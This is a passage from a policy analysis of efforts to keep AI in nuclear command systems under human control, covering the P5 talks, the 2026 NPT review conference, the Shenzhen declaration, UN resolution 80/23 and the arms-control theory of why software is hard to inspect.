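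New START's legal limits ended when the treaty expired, after the means of checking them had already lapsed. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, point out that American and Russian strategic forces are without binding limits for the first time in over fifty years. At the NPT conference in May, the head of the Russian delegation spoke of "post-New START" initiatives intended to preserve some predictability (Belousov, 2026, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). The 1988 agreement to announce missile launches did not depend on New START and remains in force.

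The loss of inspections may also make AI more influential. Satellite images of a silo don't show how many warheads are inside. Each government now has to estimate that number from intelligence, which software increasingly sorts, and can no longer use inspections to correct a wrong estimate.

### Who would be in the room

| | P5 process | NPT review conference | Shenzhen dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
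| Members | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | The treaty's 191 parties | China, Russia and the United States |
| Nuclear-armed states missing | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | The same four | The same four, plus Britain and France |
| How it decides | Informally, by agreement of all five | By consensus in practice | Not announced; presumably by agreement of all three |
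| Next meeting | No public date | 2031 | No public date |

India and Pakistan are not in the P5 or Shenzhen talks and have never joined the NPT, so any agreement the others reach on AI would not bind them and would serve only as an example.

### The P5 process

The P5 process began with a conference in London in 2009. It consists of informal discussions among officials, sometimes deputy ministers and sometimes technical experts, but never heads of state. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes the process's aim as greater mutual understanding of nuclear doctrines and postures. This aim makes it the closest of the three to what Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020.

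The P5 process has had modest results. The five states published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work. In January 2022 their leaders issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

AI has been a marginal topic in the P5 process. In May 2024 the State Department official who urged China and Russia to promise human control said that a joint P5 commitment would also be welcome. But France, which chairs the process, did not name AI in its agenda for 2026. The agenda lists strategic risk reduction, which could include AI, along with a moratorium on producing fissile material, the nuclear test ban and strategic stability.

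The five met in New York in the week of 5 October. None of their governments has described the talks, and the Arms Control Association learned of them from diplomats who asked not to be named. The five may have discussed AI, but no commitment from the talks has been made public.

A dispute about nuclear testing is also taking up much of the available attention. The United States accuses China of conducting a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. It proposed a P5 working group on the test moratoria, which might have been a useful precedent for a technical group on AI. But on 8 October, in the same week as the P5 talks, an American assistant secretary of state repeated the accusation at a public event that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational". Chinese officials are unlikely to tell American officials how they check missile warnings while the United States is publicly accusing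 them of cheating.

A joint statement on human control should still be possible, because all five powers have now made some statement on the subject. Britain, France and the United States made their promise in 2022, and China agreed to a narrower version in Lima. Russia followed in a paper for the 2026 NPT conference, claiming that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by its highest leaders. *Messages from Moscow*, in the newsletter strategicsimplicity, quotes the paper, and its writer had not seen Russia make such a statement before.

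These promises overlap on little more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A joint statement saying so would be welcome but would change almost nothing. An entry for "human control" in the P5 glossary would be more valuable, even if the five states could not agree on one definition and printed several side by side. Each government would have to write down whether its definition covers warnings as well as launches. The format suits them because a glossary is not binding and reveals no technical secrets.

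### Five drafts at the NPT conference

The 2026 review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft of the final document and then four revisions. The early drafts included language on human control, but it was dropped a day before the conference ended.

| Draft | Date | What it contained on human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
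| First draft | 6 May | A call to keep effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
| Revision 1 | 13 May | A new reference to risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Revision 2 | Before 21 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", and a call to reduce risks from AI |
| Revision 3 | 21 May | Only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
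| Revision 4 | 22 May | Discussions on risks and benefits, as in Revision 3 |

Many states supported the first draft's wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), several wanted it to refer specifically to decisions on nuclear use, and several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems. According to the association's *Into the Final Week*, this pressure led to the new reference to AI in the first revision. Supporters of some version of the language included the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea.

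Russia objected and, Sethi and Samudra report, called the reference to human control unnecessary. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, expected the deletion to satisfy states reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI.

The objection is odd, because Russia's own paper for the conference called human involvement "an absolute constant". Perhaps Russian diplomats saw no need to repeat this, or disliked accepting a promise that other states had drafted. The difference in wording may also matter, though there is no public evidence that it was Russia's reason. If Russia's leaders can switch Perimeter to an automatic mode, as the retired general Viktor Khalin wrote, they could describe doing so as "decisive human involvement", but it would be much harder to describe the hours that followed as full and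 effective human control "at all times".

Sethi and Samudra conclude more broadly that the nuclear-armed states prefer not to settle whether humans must be responsible for nuclear use, so that they can bargain over it later. The conference alone does not establish this, because only Russia's objection is on record and the United States had repeated its own promise of human control in its report to the same meeting. But if the other four did defend the text, they evidently did not do so strongly enough to keep it.

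The document as a whole failed for other reasons. Viet did not put the last draft to a decision, because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes him as calling a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme "a very important reason". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. Even if Russia had accepted the sentence on human control, the dispute over Iran would still have prevented its adoption. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

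The forum's main weakness as a place to address AI is that members, in practice, adopt a final document only as a whole and by consensus. The rules allow a vote, but only as a last resort. A dispute over a war in the Middle East can therefore block a rule on missile-warning software.

The conference's strength is that states without nuclear weapons can question those that have them. The third revision of the draft would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states a session on its national report, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions in advance. Elbahtimy considers this the most concrete proposal in the draft. Members could have asked the United States why its 2026 report left out the words "all actions critical to", Russia whether an officer must confirm every launch order, and China whether a "nuclear attack" includes a missile still in flight. A government that refused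 to answer would have had to do so in front of the other members.

According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegation proposed on the last day that the conference adopt the section on strengthening the review process as a separate decision, which would have given the idea a second chance. Japan supported the proposal, but it failed after Russia rejected it and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Members can revive the questions at the preparatory meetings before 2031, and this is probably the most useful thing they could realistically do about AI through the NPT.

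On 4 December 2026, the countries that have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting.

### Why China refuses three-way limits

The NPT drafts also showed the main obstacle to a successor to New START. The second revision called on Russia and the United States to keep to the treaty's limits voluntarily, and the third dropped every reference to the treaty. The United States considers a two-country framework outdated. Russia, China and most states without nuclear weapons reply that the two largest nuclear powers have a special duty to reduce their arsenals first.

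China objected when the first revision called for arms control frameworks to be "multilateralized". It had prevailed on a similar point at the 2022 conference, where the first draft committed the five to a dialogue on a multilateral arms control framework. The final version omitted that commitment, according to LCNP (2022), a group of American lawyers who favour disarmament.

China argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has about 620 warheads, while the American military stockpile holds roughly 3,700 and the Russian one more than 4,000. Applying New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads to all three countries would allow China to more than double its force. A limit near China's present level would require the United States and Russia to dismantle most of their warheads. Proportional limits would require China to agree to permanent inferiority.

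American planning makes the arithmetic worse. Suppose Washington wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Moscow insisted on as many as the United States. With *u*, *r* and *c* for the three arsenals, this means

*u* = *r* + *c* and *r* = *u*, so *c* = 0.

Both can be satisfied only if China has no nuclear weapons. No government has stated its terms this bluntly, but in its strategy review the Pentagon is measuring American forces against Russia and China together.

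Lists of missile locations like those under New START would also be a problem for China, which fears for the survival of its mobile launchers. Russia and the United States accepted such lists partly because each had enough weapons for some to survive an attack even if their locations were known.

China's argument that its arsenal is too small for it to join talks is getting weaker. Sethi and Samudra estimate that China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023. At that rate it would reach New START's limit of 1,550 in about nine years, although the comparison is loose because the treaty counted only deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association noted that China's 2025 white paper did not acknowledge the build-up. Unless China admits that its arsenal is growing, it cannot easily say at what size it would accept limits.

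None of this is a reason to refuse a rule about AI, because a state with 600 warheads gives up no more than a state with 4,000 by promising that officers will check every warning. China would raise its objection again if the talks turned to software that tracks mobile missiles, because limits on such software would affect the three forces very differently. An unrelated dispute could also stop the talks, as arms sales to Taiwan did in 2024.

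### The promise made in Shenzhen

Xi Jinping received Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump together in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint declaration. The first three of its four numbered paragraphs concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

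That is the entire nuclear text. It does not mention AI, set a date, place or agenda, or specify who will lead the delegations.

Reactions to the declaration were cool. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called it symbolic and noted that it announced no arms control talks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the line about nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

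Expectations before the meeting had also been fairly low. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, argued in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders and "clear directives" to begin sustained dialogues would be significant. The leaders made the commitment at Shenzhen but issued no public directives. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*, had wanted Washington to use the meeting to prepare for three-way arms control and promote transparency.

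There is mixed evidence that China's position is softening. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. But Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing." If his account is accurate, China still holds to the condition in private and has specified the size of the cut. A cut that large would leave the United States with nearly three times as many warheads as China has today.

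Because the subject is "reducing nuclear risks", the three can talk without settling any of this. Talks would also fill the gap left by older channels that have lapsed. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and the United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the summit that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. No first meeting seems to have been publicly reported by early December.

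A sensible first step would be an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches. Russia has had such an agreement with the United States since 1988 and signed a similar one with China in 2009, but the United States and China have none with each other. China has test-fired long-range missiles into the Pacific three times, most recently in July 2026, according to Perry World House. Advance notice of a test gives officers an independent reason to doubt a program that reports it as an attack. China could also join the 1971 agreement to report signs of interference with missile-warning systems.

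A rule on warning software itself would take longer, but this is probably the best of the three places to attempt it. The three countries have the satellites and radars that would detect a long-range attack, and Britain already depends partly on American warning data, so the absence of Britain and France matters less here than in talks about warheads. Perry World House argues that such an agreement would not go out of date as quickly as people fear, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. It also suggests that negotiators could refer to commercial standards for testing AI, which are partly public, so that nobody would have to describe a secret programme.

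Trump may be an obstacle. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the three-way meeting, he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards, though, he said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. A requirement that an officer read the radar data before a president hears of an attack would not regulate any AI company. American diplomats would do well to present it as a rule about missile warning, which is also the only way it fits the declaration's wording.

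## The United Nations vote of 2025 and the military AI forums

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that keep AI in nuclear command under human control. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although seven have said in some form that humans will decide on nuclear use. The nuclear powers have also not asked one another to write rules on AI into their doctrines.

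Mexico led the drafting and took the text to the First Committee, which Boulanin and colleagues had called in 2020 the only suitable UN body for the subject. Every UN member has a seat there, and a draft that passes goes to the full Assembly for a second vote. The library record of the draft, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the first co-sponsors. Other countries, including Brazil and Bolivia, joined later.

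### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), begins with a nine-paragraph preamble, which expresses concern that AI could distort the information leaders receive and leave them less time to decide, and that malfunctions, hackers or biased training data could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The preamble notes what China and the United States agreed in Lima in 2024 and urges other states to make similar declarations. It attributes the 2022 promise of human control to Britain and France but leaves out the United States, which made the promise with them. The only benefits of AI it mentions are for nuclear disarmament, such as help with verification, and not better warning or fewer false alarms.

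In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. Despite the word "demands", resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while paragraph 1 also covers the software that warns of an attack and summarises it for a leader. Read literally, it even covers a program that reroutes orders around a destroyed relay, a job people cannot do fast enough. An officer could oversee such a program, but paragraph 1 requires control as well as oversight and defines neither.

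In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish "national policies and doctrines explicitly affirming and operationalizing" two rules. Command systems that use AI must remain under human control and oversight, and they must not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly also asks these states to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they apply the rules, without prejudice to national security.

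This is close to what the SIPRI researchers proposed, but they also wanted states to publish how they intended to use AI. The request in paragraph 2 covers only how states would not use it. The omission probably does little harm, since a rival is reassured by the limits, not the intended uses.

The most demanding part of the request is "operationalizing". The United States could cite its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to show that it had already affirmed human control. To put that commitment into practice, it would have to specify who checks a machine-written summary, against which data, and what happens if that person disagrees with it. No nuclear power seems to have published this level of detail about AI.

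The rule against initiating decisions is narrower than the concerns in the preamble. A program that leaves a contradictory radar report out of its summary may cause a bad decision without initiating one. Russia could also argue that Perimeter complies even in automatic mode, because a leader has to switch it on. It is also unclear which countries paragraph 2 addresses. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term for the five it recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could reply that the request does not concern them.

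In paragraph 3, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, to be developed in existing disarmament bodies. Paragraph 4 places the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states voted against it. The Central African Republic joined them in voting against it in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

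| State | Vote | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text says too little about AI's benefits |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation on record |
| China | Abstained | Reportedly similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | The concepts need more discussion, and AI may improve nuclear command |
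| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits AI risks outside nuclear command and differences between states |

The reasons given for Russia, China and Pakistan come from an analysis by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that members also voted separately on two parts of the text, the preamble's paragraph on technical faults and paragraph 4, which keeps the subject on the agenda. Eight states in the Assembly voted against paragraph 4. Members did not vote separately on the demand for human control or the request for published doctrine, so the record does not show whether France, for example, objects to publishing a doctrine on AI or only to other parts of the text.

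On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Nearly 50 more states voted for it than for the nuclear resolution. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, was among the states that abstained on the nuclear resolution.

### Why states that promise human control voted no

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, says the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It then repeats the three countries' promise to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration therefore still endorsed that full wording in October 2025, seven months before it left out "all actions critical to" in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

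The complaint about benefits is fair, but it does not explain a vote against the resolution very well, because other governments had the same complaint without voting against it. In the explanations that followed the vote, transcribed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland, which voted in favour, said the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained and wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

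One likely reason for the stronger reaction is the scope of paragraph 1. The three Western powers promise human involvement in "critical" actions, a term they can interpret for themselves, whereas the resolution covers entire command systems, where they want to use AI. A comparison by Alice Saltini, reproduced in ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), found that the United States, China and Russia are interested in using AI for early warning and for command and control. A government with such plans may worry that critics will later cite the resolution against a program it considers harmless.

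Publication is another likely obstacle, because the Pentagon does not intend to release even its new nuclear strategy review. Mennesson and Harjani also think the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. A government can reword its own promise, as Washington did in 2026, but it can't reword a demand from the General Assembly.

The United States' general attitude to the UN also played a part. It had supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed resolution 80/58. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes its argument that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty. After the nuclear votes, the American delegate told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's refusal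 to engage in meaningful arms control, not a shortage of conferences or joint statements. The United States also wanted contentious nuclear resolutions to come up every two or three years instead of annually, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 4.

This does not explain the British and French votes. Neither country opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained on it, so they had no general objection to discussing military AI at the UN. They objected to the nuclear text, or perhaps to voting differently from Washington on a nuclear issue.

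Russia's argument that the nuclear-weapon states should talk first would be more persuasive if those states had done so. The P5 process has barely touched on AI, and Russia objected to the language on human control at the treaty conference six months later. Russia has also long disliked the terminology. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a Russian submission of December 2024 that accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. That is a reasonable concern about paragraph 1, but Russia also voted against the proposal in paragraph 3 to develop common understandings.

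India made a similar point about undefined concepts and added that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Its delegate also said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary repeated this at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. These statements are the clearest sign of India's policy on AI in nuclear forces.

In their ORF analysis, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but they argue that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other countries adopt AI so quickly. The argument has some force against a rule that names a particular kind of software, since the rule could be out of date in a few years, but much less against a requirement that an officer check the sensor data, because that requirement can stay the same when the software changes.

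North Korea had a more obvious reason to vote no, because its 2022 law on automatic retaliation would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 2.

### The sponsors' answer

The committee's rules do not allow sponsors to explain their votes on their own drafts, and Mexico seems to have made no direct public reply to the objections. The closest it came was its speech introducing the draft on 30 October, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

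Mexico's delegate said the text reflected proposals that countries had made in consultations since July, and that it would cost the UN nothing and create no new process or mechanism. The delegate argued that the Assembly had to begin addressing the danger, since doing nothing could lead to catastrophe. The resolution committed countries to little more than another discussion, which partly answers the objection that it was premature but not the complaint about benefits.

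Some supporters thought Mexico had already conceded too much. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland, however, praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced, and said this had contributed to its vote in favour.

Switzerland also made the most useful criticisms. It said the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons or explain concretely how the follow-up work should proceed. It abstained on the preamble's paragraph about malfunctions and intrusion because it thought the wording confused ordinary computer failures with those specific to AI. The distinction matters for writing rules because a ban on AI would not have prevented the American false alarm of June 1980, which was caused by a faulty chip.

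It is unclear from public reports what the Assembly did about the subject in autumn 2026. There may have been a second resolution, and the lack of a clear account is not evidence that the sponsors gave up.

The sponsors could test how sincere the Western objection was by adding a paragraph on using AI to reduce false alarms and replacing the demand in paragraph 1 with the three governments' own wording about "informing and executing" decisions. If the three still voted no, the omission of AI's benefits was probably not their main concern. The new wording would narrow paragraph 1 but still cover its most important subjects, the warnings and advice that reach a leader.

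### Four other places to discuss military AI

The General Assembly can pass a resolution even if every nuclear power objects, but it cannot make them comply. Four other possible hosts for talks differ in membership and authority.

| Host | Members | Legal force | Nuclear systems | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva exchange under resolution 80/58 | Open to all UN members | None | Discussed, but a minor topic | Russia took part; the United States stayed away |
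| REAIM summits | Invited governments; about 60 endorsed the 2024 text | None | Named in the 2024 text | The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the 2024 text; China did not |
| US-led political declaration | Nearly 60 endorsing states by late 2024 | None | In the first version only | The United States, Britain, France and Israel had endorsed it; Russia, China, India and Pakistan had not |
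| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties to the convention | Could lead to a binding protocol | Outside the convention | All except North Korea are parties |

### Three days in Geneva

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal talks. The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and campaign groups and academics took part alongside governments. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the meeting the first such gathering under UN auspices.

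Most of the discussion concerned conventional war. Speakers described programs that recommend courses of action to commanders and targeting software such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many said humans must make decisions on nuclear use.

The mixture of subjects in Geneva could be an advantage because the same officials could discuss nuclear command together with conventional software that threatens a rival's nuclear forces. Resolution 80/23 does not cover such software.

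Participants disagreed on what to do, with proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to prepare ideas for the Assembly's autumn session. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the exchange for that session (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

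The American absence is a serious weakness, because discussion of military AI cannot get very far without the country that has one of the most advanced programmes and publishes the most about it. The exchange could still help smaller countries work out what to ask the nuclear powers, for instance in the question sessions that the treaty conference considered in May.

### The REAIM summits and their nuclear sentence

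REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that began in The Hague in February 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reports that four of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, signed the first summit's joint statement. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

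The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", which states that it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This repeats the wording of the 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, and all three endorsed the Blueprint.

Pakistan's endorsement was more surprising because the country has a first-use policy and very short warning times, and the blueprint covers the information leaders receive as well as the launch. The blueprint is voluntary, and Pakistan has not published how it would apply it. Still, the endorsement shows that a nuclear-armed state outside the Western alliance can accept the wording.

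China did not endorse the blueprint, but Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima two months later. China may have objected to including the information that leads to a decision, though the blueprint covered many other subjects and China could have had other reasons.

The summits have since lost support. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. REAIM can still produce useful wording because a text does not need everyone's approval, but governments that dislike a text can decline to sign it.

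### The American declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague. One of the 12 proposals in the first version called for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, in the same words as the three-state paper. Others dealt with design, including a system's ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The Washington Examiner quotes the declaration's aim of "a responsible human chain of command and control".

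In November 2023 the United States issued a revised version without the nuclear proposal. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but it commits them to nothing specific on nuclear weapons. It is also closely associated with the United States, so it is harder for Russia or China to join without appearing to accept American leadership.

The remaining provisions could still help with nuclear software. They call for testing throughout a system's life, training for its users and a way to switch it off when it behaves unexpectedly. An officer who has to judge a machine-written warning needs both the testing and the training. The off switch is more complicated in a warning centre, because switching off a faulty program during a crisis also removes any useful information it was providing. Operators would need a practised way to continue without it.

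### Autonomous weapons talks after the 2026 deadline

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Its members began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. The group's latest mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin that year.

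Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to start those negotiations, but it did not. On 21 November members agreed to continue talks for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, though she conceded that others might view it less favourably.

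The convention includes eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, more than have endorsed a text from any of the other bodies. But it decides by consensus, so any of the eight can block an agreement. The Assembly, which does not need consensus, backed the talks in 2025 by 164 votes to 6. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea were among those opposed.

The convention covers conventional weapons, so nuclear command systems fall outside it. A new protocol would not settle whether software may warn a president of an attack, and it probably would not cover Poseidon either.

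It could still reduce nuclear risk indirectly. Suppose an autonomous drone on a conventional mission is searching for air defence radars and finds a large radar that detects incoming nuclear missiles. If the rules required a person to approve each target, an officer would have a chance to recognise the radar and call off the attack. That would make it less likely that a machine would disable a nuclear power's warning system by mistake, though it would not stop a commander who wanted to destroy the radar.

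## Why nuclear powers resist transparency about AI, and proposed ways round it

Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons since 2022, but none includes a way for outsiders to check it. A general theory of arms control, set out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), helps explain why. It starts from the fact that weapons are expensive. Two rivals should both prefer an agreement that roughly preserves the balance of power and saves them the cost of an arms race, yet states arm almost constantly and seldom agree on limits.

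Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, think states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that could help the other side in a war. They think fear of secret cheating only partly explains why arms control is difficult, since an honest state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

### The two limits on inspection

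In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other might inspect it. Inspection has to be close enough to make cheating a bad bet. It also has to reveal so little about the host's forces that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Let *m* be the amount of inspection, *D*(*m*) the chance of detecting a violation and *E*(*m*) the military advantage that the inspecting state gains. An agreement that relies on inspection is possible only if there is some *m* for which

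*D*(*m*) ≥ *D*₀ and *E*(*m*) ≤ *E*₀,

where *D*₀ is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating and *E*₀ is the greatest exposure that the host can safely allow. More inspection raises both *D* and *E*, so there may be no level that satisfies both limits.

The value of *D*₀ depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of the argument, a state gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if the inspectors catch it. It will comply if *D* × *L* is greater than (1 − *D*) × *G*, which means

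*D* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Spies and satellites can detect some arming without the help of the state being watched. When they detect enough, states can agree on limits without inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if openness did no military harm, however great the temptation to cheat. They show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

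### Missiles and software compared

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a treaty limits the warheads on each missile, and a cheat would gain as much by escaping detection as it would lose by being found out. Inspectors then need at least a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation. With one missile in ten in violation and one opened at random on each visit, as in the earlier New START example, seven visits give a chance of

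1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

Suppose also that the rival learns enough from each visit to destroy another 1 per cent of the force in a surprise attack, and that the host can tolerate 10 per cent. Any number of visits from seven to ten would then work.

Now suppose the agreement bans a hidden automatic launch mode in command software. If the mode is there, inspectors who read a share *s* of the code have a chance *s* of finding it. But there is an even chance that a cheating host shows them a clean copy and runs another, so the chance of detection is only *s*/2, and they would have to read all the code to reach 50 per cent. Each tenth of the code they read makes it 4 percentage points easier for their own side to blind or deceive the system. The host can again tolerate only 10 points, so it can let them read a quarter of the code, and no agreement is possible. Even if the inspectors were sure to see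 the real program, they would need to read half of it, which would still expose too much.

The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that a cheat would gain only a tenth of what it stands to lose.

| | Missiles | Command software | Command software, little to gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection needed | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Inspection needed to reach it | 7 visits | All of the code | 18% of the code |
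| Most inspection the host can allow | 10 visits | 25% of the code | 25% of the code |
| Is an agreement possible? | Yes | No | Yes |

If negotiators cannot make software easier to inspect, they can still choose rules that governments have little wish to break. Such rules can be useful when each side wrongly suspects the other of wanting to break them.

### Iraq, battleships and a missile factory

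Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so a thorough inspection would have shown inspectors how to reach him. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide. A government that refuses to show its command software may be just as easy to misread, since an honest state also has good reasons to refuse.

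Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had seen what a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

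In the third case, which ended better, American negotiators proposed in the early 1980s that inspectors could visit Soviet and American missile sites anywhere, at any time. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed closer monitoring of far fewer places. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes radiation detectors that used neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

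The cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and other causes were also at work. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement matters only once both governments are open to a deal in principle, and doubts that they are today. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

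### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

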